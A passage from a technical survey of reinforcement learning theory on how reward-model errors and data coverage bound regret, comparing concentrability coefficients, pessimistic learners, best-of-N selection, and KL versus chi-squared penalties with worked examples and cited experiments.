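$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\left[\left(\frac{d(s)}{\mu(s)}\right)^2\right]}$$

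where $d$ is the distribution of states that the agent reaches. A very large ratio now does little damage to the bound if it occurs only at states that make up a tiny share of the data.

They compared the largest ratio with the root-mean-square ratio on a chain of 1,000 states, using a single policy that drifts toward state 1. The agent starts between states 400 and 600, and the data cover all 1,000 states evenly. At the start, the largest ratio is about 5 and the root-mean-square ratio about 2.2. As the agent's probability gathers at state 1, the largest ratio approaches $N = 1{,}000$, while the root-mean-square ratio approaches $\sqrt{N}$, or about 32.

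The gap is smaller than it looks from these numbers. With root-mean-square errors, the older kind of bound uses the square root of the largest ratio, which is also 32 here. The coverage coefficient defined earlier is the mean squared ratio without the root, so it also reaches 1,000. Averaging can't help when a policy always ends up in one state, because only the ratio at that state matters.

Averaging helps more when the policy has moved only part of its probability. In the example with four responses, a policy might raise the probability of the worthless response D from 0.1% to 1% and leave the proportions of the others unchanged. The largest density ratio is then 10, but the coverage coefficient is only 1.08, which more accurately reflects how little the policy's answers have changed.

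Farahmand and colleagues also found that errors in late rounds matter most. Value iteration multiplies an old error by $\gamma$ in each later round. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error made 22 rounds before the last round has about a tenth of the weight of one made in the last round. Earlier bounds did not show this because they replaced the error in each round with the largest error from any round.

The finding suggests using more data in the later rounds. An experiment tested this on a chain of 100 states, with fresh samples drawn every 20 rounds. One schedule used the same number of samples each time, and the other started with few and increased the number. The constant schedule used about 0.1% more samples in total, but the increasing schedule ended with clearly more accurate values.

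### How the algorithm changes the coefficient

Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, compared several algorithms and found that their guarantees depend on very different coefficients. Ordinary approximate policy iteration replaces the whole policy in every round, so one bad round can produce almost any policy. Its guarantee therefore requires data on the states that any sequence of policies might reach.

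*Conservative policy iteration*, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, mixes a little of the new greedy policy into the current one in each round and stops when the estimated improvement becomes too small. Its coefficient compares the algorithm's starting distribution only with the states that the best policy visits.

*On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Scherrer, 2018) gives an example in which the difference is infinite. The agent begins in one state and has infinitely many actions, each leading to a different state. No distribution can give all of those states at least some fixed positive share of the data, so a coefficient that covers every policy is infinite. The coefficient of conservative policy iteration is 1 if the starting distribution matches the best policy's visits. That condition is much easier to meet than covering every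 policy, because an expert often has some idea of where a good policy would go.

| Analysis | What it compares with the data | Which policies count |
|---|---|---|
| Munos (2003) | Largest ratio after one step | Every action in every state |
| Munos and Szepesvári | Largest ratio after $m$ steps, averaged over $m$ | Every sequence of policies |
| Farahmand and colleagues | Root-mean-square ratio after $m$ steps | The best policy, combined with one or two others at a time |
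| Conservative policy iteration | Largest ratio over all discounted visits | The best policy only |

Conservative policy iteration can be slow to reach its stronger guarantee. It may need a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, while ordinary policy iteration needs a number proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these expressions equal 10,000 and about 5, ignoring the other factors. In one trial with only 100 states, the original version of conservative policy iteration ran for several million rounds before it stopped.

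Scherrer's analysis also covers an algorithm that keeps the policy from every round. It takes its first action with the newest policy, its second with the one before, and so on. This gives nearly the same guarantee as conservative policy iteration in about as few rounds as ordinary policy iteration, but its memory use grows with the number of rounds. *Policy Search* (2013) notes that the bound for ordinary approximate dynamic programming is tight and that using different policies at different steps was the only known way to improve on it.

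Scherrer then tested the algorithms on about 800 small, randomly generated problems. The original conservative algorithm was too slow to include, so he used versions with larger steps. Ordinary policy iteration varied most from run to run and tended to do worst on average. The algorithms differed most when each action led to a single state, and the differences almost vanished as the transitions became more random. This fits the theory, because randomness keeps all the coefficients small.

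Concentrability coefficients are still standard in such guarantees. In *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, Xie and Jiang (2021) prove a guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset in which the statistical error is again multiplied by $\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)^2$. *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) reports that the coefficient appears alongside the approximation error in every analysis of its kind that proves fast convergence, and leaves open whether anyone can remove it.

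These coefficients are hard to use in practice. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, point out that calculating one can require knowing everywhere any policy could lead, which is rarely possible. Practitioners also can't use the formula to decide which data to collect. In the paper's experiments, learning from a fixed dataset worked best when the data were varied and included behavior close to that of a good policy.

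### When a response is a single action

Text generation is a sequential decision problem where each token is an action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which transitions are deterministic, rewards are not discounted, and the only reward comes with the final token.

Because the reward depends only on the finished response, the whole response can also be treated as one action. No state follows that action, so there is no value function to estimate and no Bellman error to accumulate. The multiplier $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ disappears, and a policy that fully optimizes the reward model loses at most twice the largest reward error. Only the density ratio remains, in the bound $\sqrt{C^\pi \cdot \text{MSE}}$. Training can still adjust individual tokens under this description. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement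 Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves a theorem that requires only the total reward of each response and still allows for token-level information.

Response length still matters because it affects the density ratio. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If a policy makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely than the reference policy does, the whole response becomes about 145 times as likely.

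This makes any coefficient that covers all policies useless for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses. For each one, some policy produces it with certainty, but no dataset can give all of them a probability above $10^{-47}$, so the largest density ratio over all policies is at least $10^{47}$. Xie and Jiang observe that a small coefficient of the strict kind restricts the environment as well as the data, and text generation violates that restriction about as badly as possible.

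To be useful, a guarantee has to cover fewer policies. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) bounds the concentrability coefficient for policies that stay close enough to the one that collected the data. Best-of-N is similar because its density ratios relative to the reference policy can't exceed $N$. The main question is then how well the reference policy covers good responses.

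A reward model needs to be accurate on more than the best policy's responses. Model 1 in the earlier example scores the best response correctly but still causes a regret of 0.9, because it overrates D. The theorem for conservative policy iteration is consistent with this because its error term, $\varepsilon$, already includes any harm from overestimates. In Scherrer's comparison, $\varepsilon$ measures how much value the algorithm's chosen actions lose relative to the best ones, given the current value function. With one action per prompt, that loss is the regret, so the guarantee bounds regret by a multiple of itself. Scherrer lists what $\varepsilon$ may hide as a subject for further research.

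### When each step has its own reward

Some methods do reward parts of a response. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives credit to segments of a solution, so that a successful attempt at a mathematics problem accumulates reward from 0 to 1 as it proceeds. Errors can then add up over steps. Let $e(s,a)$ be the reward error at one step, and let $J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected discounted totals of true and proxy reward. For any fixed policy,

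$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\big[e(s,a)\big]$$

where $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions along the policy's own path, with later steps discounted. The total error is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average absolute error on that path. For $\gamma = 0.99$, an average error of 0.01 can add up to 1 if the errors all have the same sign, and to much less if they partly cancel. Errors on paths that the policy never takes contribute nothing.

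The regret decomposition also holds for these totals, so the bound on a full optimizer's regret grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than its square. The regret can be even smaller if the true and proxy totals both stay between 0 and 1, as they would for a well-designed measure of progress, because the total error then can't exceed 1 however many segments there are.

With step-by-step rewards, adding the same amount to every step's reward favors longer responses. If there is no discounting, an extra 0.01 per step adds 5 points to a 500-step response and 1 point to a 100-step one. Whole-response scores don't have this problem, because an offset shared by all complete responses cancels.

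### Reward errors and Bellman errors

Linear growth is consistent with the classical bound, in which the multiplier grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because the linear result is about reward errors and the classical one is about Bellman errors. A Bellman error is a failure to fit the right target. It can occur even if every reward is correct, and it can change from round to round in whatever way does most harm. A reward error makes the target wrong, and it stays the same as long as the reward model does. Value iteration could run on a faulty reward model with no Bellman error, as measured by that model's rewards, and still find the best policy for the faulty rewards instead of the true ones.

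Treating a reward error as a fresh Bellman error in each round gives bounds that are much too pessimistic. If every step's reward is wrong by at most $\delta$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this multiplies $\delta$ by at least 180, while the direct calculation gives $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\delta$. Munos found the same difference for Bellman errors when approximate value iteration converges to one value function. The multiplier then falls to $2/(1-\gamma)$, applied to the Bellman error that remains at that function.

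Language model training can have both kinds of error at once. PPO usually trains a value function alongside the policy to estimate how well a partial response will turn out. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) reports that these estimates become much more accurate when the value function is given other responses to the same prompt along with their rewards. Training with a poor value function can give credit to the wrong tokens even if the reward model is perfect, so reward model errors are not always the cause of a bad result.

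The result about late rounds applies to reward models only by analogy. Developers sometimes retrain the reward model between rounds of optimization, using fresh labels on the current policy's responses. If this worked like value iteration, the last reward model's errors would matter most, and it would make sense to save more of the labeling budget for later rounds. But old errors fade in value iteration because discounting shrinks them at each iteration, and nothing guarantees that retraining a reward model will shrink them too. If the first reward model underrates a good kind of response, the policy may stop producing it. Later rounds then collect no labels on it, and the error can last until the end of training.

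## How much depends on the reference policy's coverage?

No language model can cover every possible policy, so a useful guarantee must require less coverage. The amount it requires depends on how the learner uses its estimated rewards.

### Covering every policy or only a good one

Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition of coverage for all policies when each response is a single action. It is the largest density ratio that any policy reaches on any prompt and response:

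$$C_{\text{all}} = \sup_{\pi,\,x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Some policy always gives the reference policy's rarest response, so $C_{\text{all}}$ is 1 divided by that response's probability. In the earlier example with four responses, $C_{\text{all}}$ is 1,000. *Single-policy coverage* is the coverage coefficient of one comparator. For the policy that always gives C, the best response, it is about 5.

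The comparator can be a policy that varies its text. Suppose it gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference policy does. If the reference policy is correct with probability $p$, each correct answer becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the coverage coefficient is $1/p$. A reference policy that solves a problem in 20% of its attempts therefore has a coefficient of 5, even if there are billions of ways to word the solution. Single-policy coverage can thus be good even when $C_{\text{all}}$ is extremely large.

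A greedy learner chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. Its guarantee requires all-policy coverage, because any response with too little data might get the highest estimate by mistake. A *pessimistic* learner first lowers each estimate by a margin $b(y)$ that is at least as large as the error on that response. If $\hat y$ is the response with the highest lowered estimate and $y_c$ is the comparator's response, then

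$$r^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - b(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y_c) - b(y_c) \;\ge\; r^*(y_c) - 2b(y_c)$$

The first and last steps hold because no error exceeds its margin. The middle step holds because the learner chose $\hat y$. Regret is therefore at most twice the margin on the comparator's response, regardless of the margins on other responses.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove both kinds of guarantee for policies that give one fixed response to each prompt. They *center* the reward error by subtracting its average over the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. If $\gamma$ is the root-mean-square of the centered error and $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient of the best policy, then

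$$\text{Regret}_{\text{greedy}} \le 2\gamma\sqrt{C_{\text{all}} - 1}, \qquad \text{Regret}_{\text{pessimistic}} \le 2\gamma\sqrt{C^* - 1}$$

Their version of $C_{\text{all}}$ averages over prompts and counts only responses that the learner could end up ranking first. For a single prompt, their pessimistic learner lowers each score by $\gamma\sqrt{1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - 1}$. Model 1, the reward model that wrongly gives D the top score, has $\gamma \approx 0.032$:

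| Response | Model 1's score | Deduction | Lowered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| D | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The pessimistic learner answers C and has no regret, while the greedy learner answers D and loses 0.9. The bounds are 0.13 and 2.0.

To use this rule, developers need a value for $\gamma$, which they can't calculate without knowing the true reward. The rule would also reject D if D really deserved its score of 1.

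### When the data are comparisons

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies learning from comparisons when the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, which amounts to training only a reward model's last layer. With $n$ comparisons, the usual Bradley-Terry fit estimates the weights with an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. But this error measure barely counts features on which the compared responses rarely differed, so the estimated weights for those features can still be far off.

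A greedy learner can fail badly as a result. Zhu and colleagues prove that on some problems its expected regret is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. Under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic learner's regret falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$.

More data may not help the greedy learner, because the new comparisons can all be about other responses. Suppose the dataset compares a poor response with the best one only once, and the poor response's true reward is 1 point lower. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the poor response wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it wins, the fitted reward model ranks it above the best response, and the greedy learner chooses it. The expected regret is therefore 0.27, whether the rest of the dataset has a hundred comparisons or a million.

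Zhu and colleagues suggest that regularization during policy training, as in InstructGPT, can supply the missing pessimism. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan and colleagues also proved guarantees that depend on coverage. Huang and colleagues cite this among many such results.

Pessimism protects against errors caused by too little data, but it helps less when the reward model cannot represent the true reward. The regret bound in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* has a term for this second kind of error, and the term includes errors on the learned policy's responses as well as the comparator's. For example, a reward model can systematically overrate confident answers that are common in the data, where a margin based on the amount of data would be small. The paper also proves that no method for choosing among model classes can optimally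 balance this error, class complexity and coverage at once, although methods exist for balancing any two.

### Ratings or differences between ratings

When a dataset contains numerical ratings, developers can train the reward model to predict each rating (*pointwise*) or the difference between two ratings for the same prompt (*pairwise*). *Pointwise or Pairwise* compares the two methods when the true reward is the sum of a part the reward model can represent and an arbitrary term $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt.

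The term $b(x)$ doesn't affect which response is best, but a pointwise model is still trained to fit it. If the model can't, this training can distort the differences between responses. In pairwise training, $b(x)$ cancels. The paper gives an example in which a greedy policy based on pairwise training has zero regret with probability approaching 1 as the number of prompts grows, while one based on pointwise training still loses some true reward.

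Pairwise training also needs a reference policy that often gives responses that differ in ways that affect reward. In a simulation, the data-collecting policy strongly favored one value of the only feature that affected reward, so few pairs contained both values. Without a term that depended only on the prompt, pointwise training had lower regret than pairwise training because it could also compare ratings across prompts. As that term grew, pairwise training came to have the lower regret.

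The researchers then trained simple linear reward models on 800 prompts and tested them on 200 others. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had written 1,000 responses to each prompt, and the researchers used each of three larger reward models in turn as the true reward. With 64 or more labeled responses per prompt, pairwise training had lower regret in all three cases. With 512, its regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. InstructGPT's labelers labeled far fewer responses per prompt.

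### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

Pessimism replaces all-policy coverage with single-policy coverage, and Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do without the latter. They consider algorithms that draw responses from the reference policy and see each one's score and probability. For any such algorithm and any coverage level $C$ from 16 up to the highest that any policy reaches, there are a true reward, a reward model and a comparator with coverage coefficient at most $C$ for which

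$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \text{MSE}}$$

Drawing more samples can't remove this loss, because the scores don't contain the information that the algorithm would need.

Suppose the reference policy gives one of two answers, a common one 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time, and the reward model scores both at 0.5. The common answer's score is correct, but the rare answer's true reward is either 0 or 1. In both cases, the mean squared error under the reference policy is 0.0025. The training algorithm can't tell the cases apart, so it gives the rare answer with the same probability $q$ in each. Its regret is $0.5q$ if the rare answer's true reward is 0 and $0.5(1-q)$ if it is 1, so the regret is at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

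Here $C$ is 100 and $\sqrt{C \cdot \text{MSE}}$ is 0.5, so the unavoidable loss is half of that, or 0.25. A pessimistic learner chooses the common answer, which is the right choice if the rare answer is worthless but gives a loss of 0.5 if the rare answer is perfect.

Huang and colleagues' general proof works the same way. Their reward model gives every response the same score. They then choose the true reward based on what the algorithm does, so that it makes a mistake whether it moves far from the reference policy or stays close to it. Their true reward can be any real number, whereas rewards in the two-response case stay between 0 and 1.

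The lower bound has the same form as the Cauchy-Schwarz upper bound, so the coverage coefficient is not just an artifact of a loose proof. Huang and colleagues also designed a pessimistic algorithm that uses a chi-squared penalty and has regret of at most a constant times $\sqrt{C \cdot \text{MSE}}$.

### What best-of-N can guarantee

Best-of-N cannot always match that algorithm. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with constants and logarithms left out, Huang and colleagues prove that its regret is at most of order

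$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N \cdot \text{MSE}}$$

once $N$ is sufficiently larger than $C$, where $C$ is the comparator's coverage coefficient.

Their proof uses a second procedure that tries to imitate the comparator with the same $N$ samples. It goes through them in turn and is more likely to accept those with high density ratios. Best-of-N picks the sample with the highest proxy reward, so its proxy reward is always at least as high as the imitator's. The first term in the bound comes from the risk that $N$ samples are too few for a good imitation. The second term is the earlier limit on the average error of the responses best-of-N selects.

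Increasing $N$ shrinks the first term and raises the second. The table below uses $C = 10$ and a mean squared error of 0.0001. The formula omits constants and logarithms, so the table shows only how the terms scale, and its totals do not predict regret.

| N | C/N | √(N · MSE) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.071 | 0.27 |
| 160 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.224 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.447 | 0.45 |
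| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The best $N$ is of order $(C/\sqrt{\text{MSE}})^{2/3}$, which gives a best-of-N regret bound of order $(C \cdot \text{MSE})^{1/3}$. The unavoidable loss is of order $(C \cdot \text{MSE})^{1/2}$, which is smaller whenever $C \cdot \text{MSE}$ is below 1. In this example, the best-of-N expression is 0.1 and the unavoidable loss expression is 0.03. The ratio between them grows as reward models improve. If the mean squared error falls by a factor of 1,000, the best-of-N expression falls by a factor of 10 and the unavoidable loss by a factor of about 32.

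A better proof could not close the gap, because Huang and colleagues show that for every $N$ there is a problem with a well-covered comparator on which best-of-N has regret of at least order $\text{MSE}^{1/3}$, again ignoring logarithms. If $N$ is small, the samples contain too little information for any algorithm to match the comparator, and if $N$ is large, best-of-N selects overrated responses. $N$ controls both how widely best-of-N searches and how far the policy can move toward a high score, so no value is right for both.

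Best-of-N does better when the *uniform coverage coefficient* $C_\infty$, the comparator's largest density ratio to the reference policy, is also small. The imitator can then copy the comparator exactly by accepting each sample with probability $1/C_\infty$, and the chance that it rejects all $N$ falls exponentially with $N$. When $N$ is about $C_\infty$ times a logarithmic factor, the regret bound falls to order $\sqrt{C_\infty \cdot \text{MSE}}$, up to another logarithmic factor. If the comparator gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy, both coefficients are $1/p$, so best-of-N is nearly optimal with a well-chosen $N$.

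The two coefficients can also differ greatly. In the example behind the lower bound, the responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. With each successive response, the reference probability falls to a quarter of its previous value and the comparator's falls to half, so the density ratio doubles. If the ratio levels off after response 20, the coverage coefficient is about 7.7 and the uniform coefficient is about a million. Huang and colleagues think this resembles language models, which turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them.

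### A different worst case for every N

The proof that best-of-N can lose as much as $\sqrt{N \cdot \text{MSE}}$ uses a different problem for each $N$, so this term does not predict that regret on a single problem will grow with the square root of $N$. In the simplest version, the reference policy gives an overrated response with probability $1/(2N)$. This is rare enough that the response's reward can be off by $\sqrt{N \cdot \text{MSE}}$ without exceeding the mean squared error, but common enough that the response appears among $N$ samples at least 39% of the time.

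With a fixed reward model, regret follows a different curve. Suppose that a reward model's only error is to overrate one response by $\Delta$, that this response gets the top score, and that its reference probability is $p$. The average overestimate of the selected response is then

$$\big(1 - (1-p)^N\big)\,\Delta$$

The average overestimate grows roughly in proportion to $N$ at first and levels off at $\Delta$ once $N$ is well above $1/p$. It comes close to the bound, $\sqrt{N \cdot \text{MSE}}$, only when $N$ is near $1/p$. For Model 1, the average overestimate is 0.01 at $N = 10$, 0.63 at $N = 1{,}000$, and 1 at $N = 100{,}000$, while the bound is 0.1, 1, and 10 at the same values of $N$.

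A large coefficient therefore means that errors of a given average size can do a lot of damage, but how much they actually do depends on which responses they affect. Model 3, whose small errors are spread over all four responses, has nearly the same mean squared error as Model 1, so the theorems of Huang and colleagues give the two models nearly the same bound for every $N$. But at $N = 1{,}000$ Model 1 has a regret of 0.57, while Model 3 has essentially none.

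### Using the largest error instead

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use the largest error in place of the mean square. They study *soft best-of-N*, which draws $N$ responses and selects one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat r}$. When $\beta = 0$ this is the reference policy, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. In that limit, for rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

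$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; e_{\max}\Big(\sqrt{C_{\hat r}} + \sqrt{C_{r^*}}\Big) + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log\Big(1 + \frac{C_{\hat r} - 1}{N}\Big)}$$

Here $e_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward error. $C_{r^*}$ is 1 divided by the reference policy's total probability of giving a response with the highest true reward, and $C_{\hat r}$ is the same quantity for the highest proxy reward.

As $N$ grows, the second term goes to zero and the first stays fixed. Aminian and colleagues contrast this with Huang and colleagues' bound, which grows without limit. But rewards between 0 and 1 already limit regret to 1, so Huang and colleagues' bound still holds past $N = 1/\text{MSE}$ but is uninformative there, and the difference between the two bounds matters less than it seems to.

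The new bound separates Models 1 and 3, with a first term of about 34 for Model 1 and 0.14 for Model 3. But the earlier limit on a full optimizer's regret, $2e_{\max}$, is tighter, at 2 for Model 1 and 0.064 for Model 3, so the coverage factors in the first term are unnecessary. If a developer knew the largest error, coverage would matter only because it affects whether $N$ samples are likely to include a high-scoring response. In practice, nobody can find the largest error of a language reward model by sampling, since it may be on a response that never appears.

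In a small experiment, Aminian and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to answer prompts from a safety dataset and treated another language model's judgments as the true reward. When they selected answers with a weak reward model, quality fell at large $N$, and soft selection reduced the fall.

### Best-of-N on math problems

Huang and colleagues ran a larger experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each reference policy wrote about 20,000 responses to each problem. The researchers repeatedly drew subsets of these and used one of four reward models to select from them. With OASST, the smallest reward model, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

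The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy. The first number in each cell is for best-of-N with $N = 8{,}192$, and the second is for their pessimistic algorithm.

| Reference policy | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 / +0.9 | +4.1 / +5.6 | +12.1 / +12.0 | +13.1 / +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 / +0.3 | +1.2 / +1.3 | +5.7 / +5.4 | +5.9 / +4.8 |
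| Mistral-7B | −12.1 / +4.2 | +22.5 / +25.4 | +58.3 / +57.3 | +63.7 / +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 / +5.2 | +11.5 / +14.4 | +27.4 / +27.5 | +30.5 / +29.7 |

Each row uses the same reference policy, so coverage of correct answers is constant within a row. For Mistral-7B, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 12% with the OASST reward model and raised it by 64% with ArmoRM. This gap must come from differences between the reward models' errors. The two reward models may differ in both their average error and where their errors occur, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

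The comparison is biased toward the pessimistic algorithm, because the researchers gave it the best penalty strength for each case but held $N$ fixed for best-of-N. They report that best-of-N performs about as well when $N$ is also well chosen, as the theorem on uniform coverage predicts, since answers here are either right or wrong and the two coverage coefficients are equal. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer distinctions, such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this.

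Best-of-N was clearly better in one case, Mistral-7B with ArmoRM. Huang and colleagues suggest that pessimism can be too cautious when a reward model already scores responses too low. They also plotted each reward model's scores for another model's responses to a single problem. ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so with enough samples best-of-N would always solve that problem. ArmoRM could misjudge most of the other responses without changing this result, because only the top scores matter at large $N$.

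## Can penalties and fresh labels make errors less harmful?

The harm a reward model error does depends on how training restrains the policy, so an error that ruins one policy may hardly affect another trained on the same scores. A penalty discourages responses that the reference policy rarely gives, which are also the ones where errors are hardest to detect. Labeling the current policy's responses shows where the reward model is wrong now.

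### Exponential and linear penalties

Under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$. A *chi-squared penalty* of strength $\beta$ instead charges $\beta$ times

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

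By the same argument as for the KL penalty, $\hat r - \beta\,\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ must have the same value $\tau$ for every response that the policy ever gives. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \tau}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\tau$ takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below $\tau$ get no probability. Above it, the density ratio rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no density ratio can exceed $e^{1/\lambda}$ under the KL penalty or $1 + 1/\beta$ under the chi-squared penalty. At a strength of 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

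The two penalties are almost equal for policies close to the reference policy, so it makes sense to compare them at the same strength. Model 1, from the earlier example with four responses, wrongly gives the worthless response D the top score. Its scores lead to these policies:

| Penalty strength | Probability of D, KL | True reward, KL | Probability of D, chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
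|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.63 | 0.14% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.85 | 0.48% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 0.87 | 0.70% | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 43% | 0.52 | 1.0% | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.00 | 10% | 0.81 |

At their best strengths, the KL penalty reaches a true reward of 0.87 and the chi-squared penalty reaches 0.89, so a developer who could tune perfectly would gain little by switching. But the chi-squared penalty tolerates more mistuning. It keeps the true reward at 0.8 or higher over more than a hundredfold range of strengths, compared with a fivefold range for KL. It still fails when it is too weak, and at a strength of 0.0001 its policy always answers D.

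The penalty determines how large an error has to be before it matters. Suppose the reference policy almost always gives an ordinary answer, but gives an overrated one once in a million draws. With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, the trained policy gives the overrated answer half the time if that answer scores 0.69 higher. With a chi-squared penalty of the same strength, it would have to score about 25,000 higher. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, such a rare error is therefore harmless under the chi-squared penalty, and the dangerous overestimates are on responses that the reference policy gives fairly often.

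The same limit applies to rare responses that deserve their high scores. At $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of an excellent answer can rise from one in a million under the reference policy to at most 21 in a million. A chi-squared penalty can slow improvement even for common responses. At a strength of 0.1, the table shows a lower true reward with a chi-squared penalty than with a KL penalty.

### A charge on the coverage coefficient

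Expanding the square shows that $D_{\chi^2} = (C^\pi - 1)/2$, so the chi-squared penalty is a direct charge on the policy's coverage coefficient. (Some papers leave out the factor of one half, which halves the strength needed for the same charge.) Putting the penalty into the earlier regret decomposition gives

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi_c}\,\text{MSE}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,C^{\pi_c} + \left[\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\,\text{MSE}} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,C^{\hat\pi}\right]$$

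Only the bracket depends on the optimized policy. The possible overestimate grows with the square root of $C^{\hat\pi}$, while the penalty grows linearly, so the bracket never exceeds $\text{MSE}/2\beta$. Setting $\beta = \sqrt{\text{MSE}/C^{\pi_c}}$ then bounds regret by $2\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}\,\text{MSE}}$, which is eight times the loss that no algorithm can avoid in the worst case. For Model 1, this $\beta$ is 0.014, the bound is 0.14, and the actual regret is 0.01.

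A KL penalty offers no such protection, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and a huge coverage coefficient. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability to a single response with a reference probability of $e^{-30}$, which is not unusual for one particular sentence. Its KL divergence is only about 2.7, less than that of best-of-100, but its coverage coefficient is about 100 billion. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make the general point that a bound on KL still allows density ratios to grow exponentially. Their guarantee for KL-penalized training therefore has to assume that the reference policy covers every policy within a given KL distance.

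*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a reward model that fails for lack of data. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. It gives two rare answers, one perfect and one worthless, with probability $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the data. All other answers are worthless. With $n = 100$, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then confuse them.

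We can't expect a learner to find the perfect answer in that case, but it could still do about as well as the safe answer. At a penalty strength of 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare answer 99.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the chi-squared policy. With the best strength for each, the KL policy loses 0.08 relative to the safe answer and the chi-squared policy loses 0.01. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* also gives a more elaborate example in which the KL penalty fails at every strength.

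The paper turns the idea into a training method called χPO, which changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. χPO replaces the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to applying the KL and chi-squared penalties together. The KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, as the derivation requires, and the chi-squared penalty provides the guarantee. With $n$ comparisons, regret shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}/n}$, although the constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

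The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a baseline. At a standard penalty strength of 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO won 38.0%. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, χPO stayed between 50.6% and 52.8%, while DPO fell from 14.7% after one pass to 0.5% after four. These results fit the calculation for Model 1, where the chi-squared penalty helped mainly when the penalty strength was too low.

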